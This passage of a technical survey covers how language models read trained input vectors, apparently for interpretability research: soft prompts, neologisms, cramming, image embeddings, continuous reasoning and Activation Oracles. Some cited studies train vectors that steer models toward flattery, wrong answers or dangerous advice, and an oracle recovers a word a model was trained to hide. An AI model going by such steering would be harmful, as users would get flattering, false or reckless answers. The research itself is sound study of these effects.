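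Both sets of vectors reproduced the behaviour and did almost equally well on the output test. The prepended vectors closed 97% of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the written instruction, and the framed vectors closed 99%.

The descriptions differed much more. When asked what the prepended vectors meant, the model's best answer was "You asked me to summarize your initial instruction in a concise way." Another answer was "Rewrite." For the framed vectors, it answered "Be concise." and "It instructs me to be concise in my responses." A second pair of soft prompts made the model respond in Spanish. Asked about the prepended version, the model replied in Spanish but didn't name the instruction. For the framed version, it answered in English, "Please respond in Spanish."

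The study also ran sparse autoencoders on the activations at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. For the prepended "concise" vectors, the reconstruction error was highest at layer 17, about halfway through the model, at roughly 50 times the error for random real tokens. This is a clear failure of the internal-state test, since a string of random tokens is itself unlike ordinary text and therefore a lenient comparison. For the framed vectors, the error at that layer was close to the random-token level. The two versions of the Spanish pair were closer together at every layer measured, but the largest gap was again at layer 17.

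A third target, the voice of a literary narrator, had no written instruction. The study steered the model towards that voice and trained vectors to reproduce the result. For this target, framing closed less of the divergence than prepending did (66% compared with 76%). The error at layer 17 still fell from 0.209 to 0.053. The descriptions became short commands such as "Emulate J.G. Ballard", and some of them named characters who don't exist.

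The table shows how many of the features that the target activated at layer 17 also appeared for the soft prompts.

| Target | Features active for the target | Shared by the prepended vectors | Shared by the framed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Responding in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary narrator | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

The shared features for the framed "concise" vectors included ones for conciseness and brevity, while those for the prepended vectors were mostly detectors of anomalies and noise. But only 36 of 532 features (7%) were shared for the framed vectors, so they didn't recreate the internal state that the written instruction causes. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a shorter account from the same site, claims that a prepended Spanish prompt activates "little to nothing" related to Spanish. The longer account gives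 10 shared features, though it doesn't list the Spanish-specific ones among them.

The counts also depend on how many features each soft prompt activates. For the literary narrator, the prepended vectors activated 21 features at layer 17, all of which were among the target's 3,579. The framed vectors activated 92, of which 73 were among the target's, so they shared more features with the target but a smaller proportion of their own.

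The frame may account for part of the improvement. In "Be ___.", the vectors' positions can attend to "Be", which also begins the written instruction "Be concise." One feature that appeared for all the framed vectors normally responds to command verbs in a user's message, and an ordinary word in that slot might also activate it. Moving the prepended vectors into the frame after training, and the framed vectors out of it, would separate the effect of the surrounding words from that of the trained vectors.

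The study clearly shows that two soft prompts can produce nearly the same output while causing very different activations and descriptions. It used only one small model and three targets, so it can't show how general the effect is.

### Teaching a model a new word

A trained vector can also serve as a new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one embedding to Gemma 3 4B's vocabulary for each new word and trained only that embedding, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer." Each word had 2,100 training examples, each with a question, an answer of the desired kind and an answer of the model's usual kind. The loss fell as the desired answer became more likely, both in itself and relative to the usual one.

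They then asked the model what each word meant. To check a description, they put it into the request in place of the word and measured the behaviour again. In the table, 0% is the model's default behaviour and 100% is the level in the training examples, so a value above 100% means the model went further than the examples.

| Behaviour | Trained word | Model's description of it | Best one-word synonym |
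|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The model had never seen a description of any of these words in training, yet most of the descriptions it wrote produced the intended behaviour nearly as well as the vectors did. This is much stronger evidence on the content test than a plausible-sounding definition, because a description that only fitted the surrounding question would not change the model's behaviour in the right way. The exception is frequent use of "like", a habit that the vector caused but the description mostly failed to convey.

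Gemma offered some odd synonyms, such as "lack" for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people wouldn't expect them to have this effect. "Lack" is an ordinary token, so here text reproduced part of the trained vector's effect.

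The behaviour can affect the description here too. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms, they included the original request to make sure that it activated the word. In one example they asked for five synonyms of the word trained to produce long answers and got nine. Synonyms such as "lengthy" and "voluminous" were accurate, but a model that has begun to produce long text might also be more likely to produce words for length.

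### What the training context contributes

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* suggests that new words become describable because they are trained inside a sentence frame. The frame already indicates that an instruction is coming, so the vector only has to supply its content. Varying the frame during training also makes solutions that work in only one phrase less likely. Hewitt and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their new words combined better with one another and with negation after training in several kinds of request. Training on definitions isn't necessary, because their words became describable after training in requests alone.

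But a frame doesn't guarantee that the vector works in other contexts. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained new words for harmful traits, such as giving dangerous advice about extreme sports, in three frozen models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. They wanted to attach each trait to a word that users can't type and then delete the word. They trained each word mostly in questions, such as whether an answer contained the trait or which of two answers contained more of it. The models learned to answer these two kinds of question with 93% to 100% accuracy for nearly every word.

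When Africa and Holmes used the same word as the entire system prompt, it had little effect. They measured how much each prompt raised the log-probability of a reckless answer relative to a safe one. A written instruction to give dangerous advice raised it by 4 to 14 nats, which multiplies the relative probability by about 55 to 1.2 million. The trained word raised it by 0.6 to 1.6 nats in Qwen3.6-27B, a factor of about 2 to 5, and had no effect in Gemma 4 31B. In OLMo 3.1 32B, any one-word system prompt had a similar effect, so that result is uninformative.

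The models could still use these vectors to recognise the trait almost perfectly. Training had made the vectors work as names for the trait, but had never placed them alone in a system prompt. Training a word only in requests seems to cause the opposite weakness. In trials with two smaller Qwen models, words trained in the form "Give me a ___ answer" failed the recognition or comparison test in 11 of 12 combinations of model, trait and loss, while the words trained in questions nearly always passed.

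Recognising a trait and describing it were also different abilities. Africa and Holmes asked each model 90 times what its extreme-sports word meant. Qwen most often answered "imbalance", and its rarer answers included "risky" and "careless". Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied", and OLMo's were "entity" and "object". So even extensive training in natural sentences doesn't ensure a correct description, perhaps because these words had to separate two kinds of answer, and any feature that did so would be enough.

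Distance from real tokens also did not predict which vectors would cause unusual activations. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned each model to show the trait when the new word was the system prompt, then compared the resulting activations with those for over 1,000 typed system prompts. OLMo's word had stayed close to the embedding of "thing", where it started (cosine about 0.77), yet after fine-tuning its activations were the most isolated of the three trained words. A random vector of normal length was further from the vocabulary than any trained word, but after the same fine-tuning its activations were only at the edge of the range for typed prompts. Before fine-tuning, only Qwen's trained word caused activations clearly outside that range.

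The length of the vectors may also matter. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training could make new embeddings unusually long. Adding a penalty that kept their length near 1 tended to improve the new words somewhat when training used several kinds of request. Because layers change the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, a long soft prompt might stay unusual for many layers regardless of the words around it. Africa and Holmes limited the length of their words to about that of a typical token. Repeating the Gemma experiment with the same limit would show how much of the high reconstruction error at layer 17 comes from length and how much from the missing frame.

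## How much text one trained vector can force out of a model

Most soft prompts have a modest target, such as a label or a style of answer. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) took on the much harder task of training a single input embedding until a frozen model reproduced a whole passage of text. This procedure is now known as cramming. The passage can be anything, so cramming measures how far one trained vector can control a model's output.

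### One vector for each passage

The trainer places a vector e in front of a passage x_1, …, x_n and adjusts only e, by gradient descent, to reduce

L(e) = −Σ log p(x_i | e, x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Kuratov and colleagues train a separate vector e for each passage, for up to 5,000 steps. During training, the model predicts each token from e and the correct earlier tokens (teacher forcing). To recover the passage, they give the model e alone and let it generate text.

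Some tokens are easy to predict without any vector, so the length of the passage exaggerates what the vector contributes. Information gain corrects for this:

C = H(x) − H(x | e)

Here H is the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives the right token. It is computed once without the vector and once with it. If the model alone gives the right token a probability of 1/8, that token adds 3 bits to H. If the vector raises the probability to nearly 1, the token adds almost 0 bits, so the gain is almost 3 bits.

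The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. A passage counted as recovered if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly under teacher forcing.

| Text | Longest passage (tokens) | Extra correct tokens due to the vector | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

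The model did as well on fan fiction as on old books, even though it can't have memorised the fan fiction, which is newer than its training data. With random words, the longest passage it could reproduce was half as long, but the gain in bits barely changed. The vector seems to have a roughly fixed capacity in bits, so it can reproduce longer passages when the model can guess much of the text. Kuratov and colleagues found that passages that needed fewer bits than this capacity came out perfectly, and that for longer ones the vector removed a roughly constant number of bits. The capacity depends on the model (Pythia 160M managed only 80 tokens) and grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

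### What a vector can hold

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes log₂(128,256), or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, nominally enough to specify about 3,860 arbitrary tokens. With greedy decoding, the 128,256 possible one-token prompts lead to at most 128,256 different texts, a negligible share of the passages one might want, so no real token could do what a crammed vector does.

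In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) measured an average gain of 4,391 bits from one trained vector over an average of 1,438 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. That is about 3 bits per token and 7% of the vector's nominal capacity. The model's own knowledge of language supplies the rest of the information needed to produce the text. They also found that less probable tokens tended to need more training steps (a rank correlation of 0.59 between steps and surprisal).

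Cramming text into a vector doesn't save storage space. Kuratov and colleagues calculated that the plain text takes up about 0.8 times as much disk space as the vector.

### How 99% accuracy can fail completely

Under teacher forcing, a model that predicts a wrong token still gets the right one before its next prediction, but when it writes freely, it has to continue from its own mistake. Tarasov and colleagues took vectors that had reached 99.1% accuracy on passages of 1,568 tokens and let Llama 3.1 8B write from them. On average, 0.4% of the tokens matched the original passages.

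Each passage had only about 15 errors, but in all 50 passages they included the first two tokens, where errors do the most harm. This is probably because there is little or no earlier text to help predict those tokens, and the first token counts as only one of 1,568 in the loss. Tripling the loss weight of the first two tokens reduced first-token errors to 28% of passages, but the second token was still wrong in 96%. Another set of vectors reached 99.96% accuracy under teacher forcing and 40% in free writing. The free-writing score had a standard deviation of 49 points, so the model evidently reproduced some passages almost completely and others hardly at all.

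To avoid such failures, Tarasov and colleagues lengthened the passage one token at a time. They trained the vector until the model produced the first token, then added the second and kept training the same vector until both were right, and so on. They stopped when 1,000 steps weren't enough for a new token or the total reached 10,000. This method produced the average of 1,438 tokens, all correct under teacher forcing.

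A vector that gives perfect accuracy under teacher forcing can still produce errors when the model writes freely. The paper's main results list 100% accuracy for free writing too, but an appendix gives 68.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training had stopped as soon as the right token had the highest score, however narrow its lead. The software adds up attention in a different order when it generates text step by step, and the tiny numerical differences can reverse a near-tie. Requiring a lead of at least 1 and giving extra weight to tokens that fell short raised free-writing accuracy to 100%, but reduced the average passage to 700 tokens. Making the software calculate as it had in training instead recovered most of the lost tokens without shortening the passage. The capacity figures therefore depend partly on how one runs the model, though one vector still produces hundreds of tokens under the strictest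 of these tests.

### Damage to other abilities

If the vector only repeated a passage's content, placing it before that passage should barely reduce the model's accuracy. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks where guessing would score 25%: HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short text, and ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions. For each item, they crammed the text into a vector and gave the model the vector followed by the text.

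| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, vector and text | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, vector and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |

Failed cramming can't explain these drops, because the scores with a vector include only items whose text the model had reproduced perfectly under teacher forcing. A more likely reason is that the loss measures only how well the model predicts the tokens within the passage, not what it predicts after it.

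They also used MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and had the model write its answers after five worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.2% normally and 62.7% with a random vector in the prompt. With the worked examples crammed into a vector, it scored 48.1%. With both the examples and the question crammed, it scored 0% and never gave a readable answer.

The 0% may not reflect damage to the model's abilities. In the random-vector control, the model must have read the question as text, because a random vector contains no question. Tarasov and colleagues don't make clear whether the question also appeared as text after the fully crammed vector. If it didn't, the model may have started writing out the exam, which is what the vector was trained to make it do. The fall to 48.1% is better evidence of damage, although losing the worked examples as text could account for some of the fall.

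The result for the random vector is more relevant to off-manifold vectors in general. In Llama 3.1 8B, putting an arbitrary vector in the prompt caused a drop of only half a percentage point, so an unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain the disruption. Across the four models tested, the largest drop with a random vector was 4.3 points, in SmolLM2. Repeating the test with random vectors of exactly the same length as the trained ones would help rule out an effect of length.

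### Where the damage happens

In some layers, 20% to 60% of the attention from later positions goes to the crammed vector. Models normally give much of their attention to the first position, whatever is there, so this share alone doesn't show that the vector harms the model by distracting it from the text. Averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the crammed vector got 38% of the attention, compared with 71% for the ordinary first token.

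Tarasov and colleagues tested the distraction explanation with attention knockout. In a chosen layer, they blocked every later position from attending to the vector, so the softmax divided all the attention among the other positions. They then measured how well the model reconstructed the passage under teacher forcing and its score on 512 HellaSwag items. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 40% on HellaSwag with no blocking and its usual 62% with all 32 layers blocked, which removed the vector's influence entirely.

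Blocking a single early layer sharply reduced reconstruction but left the HellaSwag score the same or slightly better. Blocking any one of the late layers where the vector got the most attention changed almost nothing. The team then blocked layers cumulatively. When they worked up from the first layer, blocking the first several was enough to bring HellaSwag back to about 62%, while reconstruction got steadily worse. When they worked down from the last layer, the score stayed near 40% through most of the network and recovered only when the blocking reached the early layers. Pythia 1.4B and SmolLM2 1.7B, which have 24 layers each, showed the same pattern.

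So the damage comes from what attention copies from the vector to the text positions in the early layers. By the late layers, those positions already carry the vector's influence in their own residual streams, so cutting them off from the vector no longer helps. The heavy late attention to the vector is a symptom of the damage. It may add little because the vector's position has small value vectors in those layers, but Tarasov and colleagues didn't report their sizes.

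The experiment shows that the amount of attention a vector gets is a poor measure of its effect, even though the vector reaches the text only through attention in the early layers.

### Forced output or stored meaning

Several results suggest that a model reproducing 1,438 tokens from one vector is not processing the vector as a dense summary of the passage. In one experiment, Tarasov and colleagues replaced all the transformer layers of SmolLM2 1.7B with random ones, keeping its trained embeddings and output matrix. One vector still produced 148 tokens, compared with 335 in the trained model. The random layers had learned nothing about language, so cramming can work without processing the passage's meaning.

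The information gain in the randomised model was 4,396 bits, or about 30 bits a token, which is more than the 17 bits needed to pick any token from Llama's vocabulary. The measure can go this high because it also counts the bits needed to overcome confident wrong predictions, so it isn't strictly the amount of information in the vector. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) likewise reports that trained off-distribution inputs can steer untrained networks. It also reports that soft prompts could not optimally adapt a network trained on coins of every possible bias to a mixture of two coins.

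Crammed vectors for the same passage can also be very different. Kuratov and colleagues trained several from different starting points and found that two vectors for one passage were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. Points on the line between two working vectors gave errors in every case they examined. Tarasov and colleagues started from the same vector and varied only the size of the training steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting vectors were about 1.5 times as far from one another as from their starting point.

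The most direct check is the content test, which measures whether the model can use what the vector contains. Tarasov and colleagues removed the text and gave SmolLM2 only a vector from which it could reproduce that text. Its score fell from 52.4% to 34.6% on HellaSwag, from 68.7% to 30.9% on ARC-Easy, and from 36.7% to 22.9% on ARC-Challenge, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The scores above 25% may not reflect the vector, because some wrong endings look implausible even to a reader who hasn't seen the beginning. A control with neither the text nor the vector would show whether they do.

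Some evidence suggests that the model's knowledge of language helps it decode the vectors. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) had models produce a whole passage in one pass, without feeding their output back in. The input was one vector e followed by many copies of a second vector m. Llama 3.1 8B produced 724 tokens of natural text this way but only 512 of random words, which led them to suggest that the vectors encode something more abstract than a list of tokens.

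They also found that copies of a single vector failed even on two-token texts. The attention formula explains why. Identical inputs produce identical values, and any weighted average of identical values is the same. All positions in Llama therefore stay identical through every layer and predict the same token. Adding e lets the positions differ, because each copy of m can give e a different weight depending on its position. Those weights must then help determine which token the model predicts at each position, unlike how a model reads a sentence.

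Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, looked for meaning in these pairs of vectors. They trained pairs for texts, misspelled copies and paraphrases, and plotted them in two dimensions. The m vectors for different versions of a text tended to cluster, but the e vectors clustered only weakly. Forcing e to resemble a standard sentence embedding ruined the reconstruction. Requiring only that similar texts get similar e vectors did not harm it. Many vectors can produce a given text, so training can find ones arranged by meaning, but that doesn't show that the model uses the arrangement.

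Tarasov and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the activations at the passage's positions towards those the plain text produces without the vector. Applied to the first 4 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty raised the average amount of text one vector could force out from 1,438 tokens to 1,795. In a smaller set of runs, applying it to all 32 layers cut the average from 1,298 tokens to 193. Some conflict between matching the ordinary activations and forcing out the text is unavoidable, because the final activations determine the predictions. If they matched the ordinary ones exactly, the model would predict only what it would have predicted without the vector.

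An exact reconstruction shows that the vector and the frozen model together specify the passage, and that changing the vector can change the output in exactly the intended way. But a vector can also make the same model write 792 tokens of random words, so getting a text from a trained vector is very weak evidence that the model had any tendency to write it.

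## Images, continuous reasoning and other vectors that models learn to read

Image vectors avoid the main weakness of crammed vectors, which is that each crammed vector is trained to produce a particular text. Image vectors come from a single function that is trained on many captioned images and then applied to new ones. When the model correctly names the animal in a new photograph, the photograph's vector can't have been fitted to that answer.

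If the language model stays frozen during training, it has to process the vectors with abilities it already had from text, but if its weights also change, it may have learned to process them during that training.

### One linear map for every image

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) trained a vision encoder to turn images into input embeddings for an unchanged language model. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, froze the encoder too and trained only a linear map between the two networks:

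p_i = W v_i

Here v_i is the encoder's vector for one patch of the image and p_i is an input embedding for GPT-J. When the encoder is CLIP, each image produces 144 patch vectors of 3,072 numbers each. GPT-J's embeddings have 4,096 numbers, so W has about 12.6 million entries, which training adjusted to make the correct captions more likely. A linear map can rotate, stretch and combine the encoder's features, but it can't apply a rule such as "if there is a beak and also water, write 'duck'", so the encoder or GPT-J has to apply rules of that kind.

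Merullo and colleagues compared image encoders trained on different amounts of language. The caption score is higher when a generated caption contains informative words that also appear in human captions. The animal test used photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Caption score | Captions naming the right animal | Visual questions, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
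| CLIP | Images with captions | 54.9 | 59% | 33.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Images with category labels | 36.2 | 43% | 27.6% |
| BEIT | Images only | 22.3 | 13% | 24.9% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | Nothing | 4.8 | 0.4% | 25.3% |
| No image | | | | 20.6% |

The random encoder is an important control because its map went through the same training. GPT-J could hardly describe anything with it, so the map alone doesn't produce the captions. On the visual questions, the random encoder still beat having no image by almost 5 points. The map may have worked partly as a soft prompt that encouraged suitable answers, so only the further 8 points gained with CLIP are good evidence of information from the image.

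GPT-J can also embellish. Merullo and colleagues point out that once it has written "the beach", it may add "building a sandcastle" because those phrases appear together in text. Such associations can't explain how it names the right animal.

Training more of the system didn't reliably help. Merullo and colleagues also trained MAGMA, which uses CLIP and GPT-J but tunes the encoder and adds trainable parts to the language model. It scored 47.5 on the same captions, below the frozen version's 54.9.

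They concluded that language models and vision models represent concepts in structurally similar ways. The map's success is some evidence for this, but they also tested it directly by checking whether animals with similar vectors in an image encoder had similar vectors in GPT-J. Across images and captions of ten animals, the correlation was very low. The map may only need to find a limited set of directions that GPT-J can use, which doesn't require the two spaces to have the same overall shape.

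### How far image vectors lie from words

Image vectors that a model reads well can still be far outside the token region. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured the lengths of image vectors at the input of four released models. All four belong to the trained case because their developers also tuned the language model.

| Model | Average length of image vectors | Average length of token embeddings | Ratio |
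|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

Image embeddings also point in unusual directions. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) trained a LLaVA-style model on top of Qwen2.5-3B. For most image patches, the closest token embedding had a cosine of only about 0.1, and the closest tokens were often strings such as "_status". A random vector would match its closest token about as well if the roughly 150,000 token embeddings pointed in independent directions in 2,048 dimensions. At the model's output, however, the highest-scoring words at the same positions were often relevant, such as "tail" and "belly" for parts of a cat.

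The input looks similar when the language model is frozen. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) connected three frozen language models to three vision encoders through small trained networks. The image vectors were longer than text vectors in all nine combinations, often by a factor of 10 to 100 or more.

This seems to conflict with the GPT-J experiments, in which word embeddings with very large norms lost their meanings. The difference may be that the early layers have to add information at a word's own position, whereas training can build that information into an image vector from the start. Normalisation still lets the text positions copy from the image vector through attention, however large its norm.

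### What image vectors resemble inside a frozen model

Krojer and colleagues found evidence that image vectors already resemble partly processed text when they enter the model. They ran about three million short image descriptions through each frozen model and stored activations from eight layers. For each image vector, they looked up the five stored activations, from any layer, that were most similar in direction. GPT-5 judged whether any of the words those activations belonged to fitted the image.

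By this test, 68% of image vectors were interpretable, averaged over layers and fifteen models. The share was 32% when the same vectors were compared with token embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens. Even for image vectors at the input, the closest activations tended to come from middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. The image vectors then changed little. In the frozen models, their cosine similarity to their starting direction often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while for text it fell below 0.4 within about four layers.

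The judge was lenient. It accepted a vector if one of five words fit, even if that word described something elsewhere in the picture. But when Krojer and colleagues repeated the test on a connecting network trained for only 100 steps, the judge accepted 12% of vectors, compared with 71% after full training. The judge's leniency and the visual vocabulary of the descriptions therefore explain only a small part of the result.

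Even the closest matches were not very similar. At layer 16, the highest cosine similarities in several models clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4, and a cosine of 0.4 is an angle of 66 degrees. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, likewise found that image, video and audio vectors stayed separate from text vectors throughout a frozen model, although their similarity to text increased in the middle layers.

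Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, applied something close to the internal-state test. They connected CLIP to a frozen Gemma 2 2B with a linear map, then ran the image activations through sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma's text activations. The autoencoders reconstructed the image activations poorly in the early layers. The reconstruction error, the number of active features and the match between feature labels and image content all stabilized at around layer 18 of 26.

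Image vectors seem readable from the input in Krojer and colleagues' study but misaligned until late in Venhoff and colleagues' study. Krojer and colleagues accept a match with text from any layer, whereas an autoencoder for layer 2 is trained only on text activations from layer 2. An image vector at layer 2 that resembles layer-8 text would therefore pass the first test and fail the second. Vector length also affects the second study's results, because Venhoff and colleagues measured squared error without dividing by the activation's size. Making a vector 10 times longer multiplies its squared error by 100 even if the relative error stays the same. The match with feature labels depends less on length, so it is better evidence for a late change.

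Shukor and Cord also asked whether images use different parts of the network from text. They scored each weight by its size and the activity it receives, and kept the highest-scoring weights for each dataset. The overlap between the sets for one image dataset and one audio dataset was 0.67 (shared weights divided by all weights in either set). Random sets would overlap by 0.54 if each contained 70% of the weights, and by 0.33 if each contained 50%. Large weights also tend to score highly for any input, which inflates the overlap. Running the model on one modality with only the weights selected for another reduced its performance only slightly, which is stronger evidence that modalities share weights.

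Resemblance to text doesn't show that the model uses the content, and Krojer and colleagues did not test whether their readings affect behaviour. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Schwettmann and colleagues that provides some causal evidence. In a frozen text model with a linear map, they found neurons in deeper layers that respond to particular visual concepts and affect the words of the caption.

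### When the language model learns too

Training the language model seems to make its layers change the image vectors more. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model, Krojer and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between an image vector and its starting direction fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers. The vectors changed much less in their models with frozen language models, though Qwen2-VL also differs from those models in its data and image processing.

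To test whether such changes matter, Kim and colleagues trained a version of their model in which image positions couldn't gather information through attention, though text positions could still attend to them. On tests that depend heavily on vision, the score fell from 39.3 to 24.9 with Qwen2.5-3B and from 45.0 to 40.8 with the 7B model.

Even after training, a model may handle image vectors differently from words. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced image vectors with the token embeddings closest to them in meaning, and the early layers attended more to those positions. Image vectors can also be much longer than token embeddings, which makes their direction harder to change. In LLaVA-1.5, an update of length 1 at right angles to the vector turns the average token embedding by 43 degrees but the average image vector by only 1.4 degrees. Li and colleagues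 added a normalisation layer that brought image vectors to the length of token embeddings, then trained the model. Its scores rose on image benchmarks and also on text-only ones such as MMLU. The original model had learned to use the longer vectors but hadn't fully overcome the disadvantage of their length.

### Feeding a final activation back in

A model can also produce its own off-manifold inputs. Hao and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". During intermediate reasoning, a Coconut model uses its final activation h_t as the next input, instead of picking a token and feeding that token's embedding back in. After several of these "continuous thoughts", the model goes back to writing text.

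Ordinary training shapes the hidden state h_t for predicting a token, but never feeds it to the first layer as input. Coconut therefore trains the language model to take h_t as input, replacing more of the written reasoning with continuous thoughts at each stage. Training-free mixture methods skip this step, but their inputs are at least averages of token embeddings.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of continuous reasoning in chess, explains the appeal of the method. A continuous thought never has to be reduced to one word, so it could in principle represent several possible next steps at once, as in a breadth-first search, which examines all the options at one depth before going deeper.

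A correct answer doesn't show that this happens. The trained weights might be enough to compute the answer directly from the question, with the thoughts contributing little besides extra positions for computation. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used steering to disturb both the thoughts and the tokens of written reasoning. The thoughts were hardly sensitive to this, unlike the written tokens. In further experiments on the benchmarks MMLU and HotpotQA, Coconut consistently relied on accidental patterns in the data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the thoughts act as uninterpretable placeholders. *The Weight of Silence* likewise makes a causal case, in chess, that the model's ability comes from its weights rather than from the "scratchpad" of thoughts.

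The model may be insensitive to steering for other reasons. Later layers may correct the disturbance, or several thoughts may carry the same information, so that damaging one doesn't remove it. A more telling test is to insert the thoughts from one problem while the model solves another. If the answer changes to suit the first problem, the thoughts carry its content. If nothing changes, the placeholder explanation becomes much more likely. The shortcut results are harder to attribute to other causes, because they concern what the whole system learned and don't depend on how robust any one vector is.

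These findings count against Coconut's training more than against continuous reasoning in general, because the small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch kept several candidates in their vectors. But training a model with continuous thoughts doesn't guarantee that it will use them to reason.

### Models trained to answer questions about activations

Activation Oracles are language models fine-tuned to read another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave them activations as inputs, along with a question in ordinary language. In one demonstration, the activations came from a model fine-tuned to play Taboo by hinting at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the goal of the game and the secret word, "tree".

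*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes three parts of the standard training. The first is a set of questions and answers about activations from conversations, and the second is a series of yes/no classification tasks. In the third, the oracle receives activations from web text and predicts the tokens that came before or after them. This last task needs no human labels because the text supplies the answers.

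Training a model to read activations makes the readings much more dependable than copying activations into a model without that training. When Ramati and colleagues did the latter, most choices of layers gave nonsense. Karvonen and colleagues tested trained readers, called oracles, on tasks far from their training data and found that even narrowly trained ones often generalised well. Adding more varied training tasks consistently improved them.

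The oracle may give a correct answer that the activation didn't contain. Suppose an activation comes from the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The oracle could reconstruct that text from the activation and answer "Paris" from its own knowledge, even if the other model hadn't computed the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this the text-inversion confound. It is less of a problem in the Taboo example if the conversation never mentions the word, but the oracle might still guess the word from the hints. A useful control is to give a model the same question and the conversation's text without the activations.

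The same paper proposes inserting activations from several layers and positions, training on text that the examined model generated, and scaling up the inserted vectors. The last proposal suggests that vector length matters even when a model has been trained to read such vectors.

If an oracle succeeds, the activation contains information that a trained reader can extract. But the original model may not use that information, and may not be able to describe the activation when it is fed back in.

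### What training covers

Image models show that a language model can use content carried by vectors outside the region of its token embeddings. LLaVA-1.5's image vectors remain about 37 times as long as its token embeddings, even though its developers trained both the connecting network and the language model. As with ordinary soft prompts, the training doesn't penalise distance from real tokens.

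How reliably the model reads these vectors depends more on what the training covered. Krojer and colleagues trained one connecting network only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. The share of interpretable vectors fell by 34 points, and the remaining words were generic, such as "upper" and "background". When they trained the language model as well, the share still fell by 30 points. The vectors entered the model in the same way as before, but the task hardly required the network to preserve what the objects were.

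A model that reads photographs well may misread a random vector of the same length, because no training image would have produced such a vector. Varied training can extend the range of vectors a model can read, as it did for Activation Oracles, but only tests on new kinds of input can show how far. When the language model is frozen, the map or encoder that supplies the vectors determines this range, and the model has learned nothing about vectors from any other source.

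## Whether the same output means the same internal computation

A model can respond correctly to an inserted vector through a computation that it doesn't use for text. The two soft prompts for "Be concise." are weak evidence of this, since they changed Gemma 3 4B's output almost equally but produced very different activations. Different activations don't prove a different computation, however, because later layers may ignore the difference. To find out, one has to know which parts of an activation affect the output and whether ordinary text ever changes those parts.

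### Switching on a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching. In this method, an experimenter runs a model on one prompt (the base) and replaces some of its activations with those from another prompt (the source). Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction v of length 1:

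patched = base + (v·source − v·base) v

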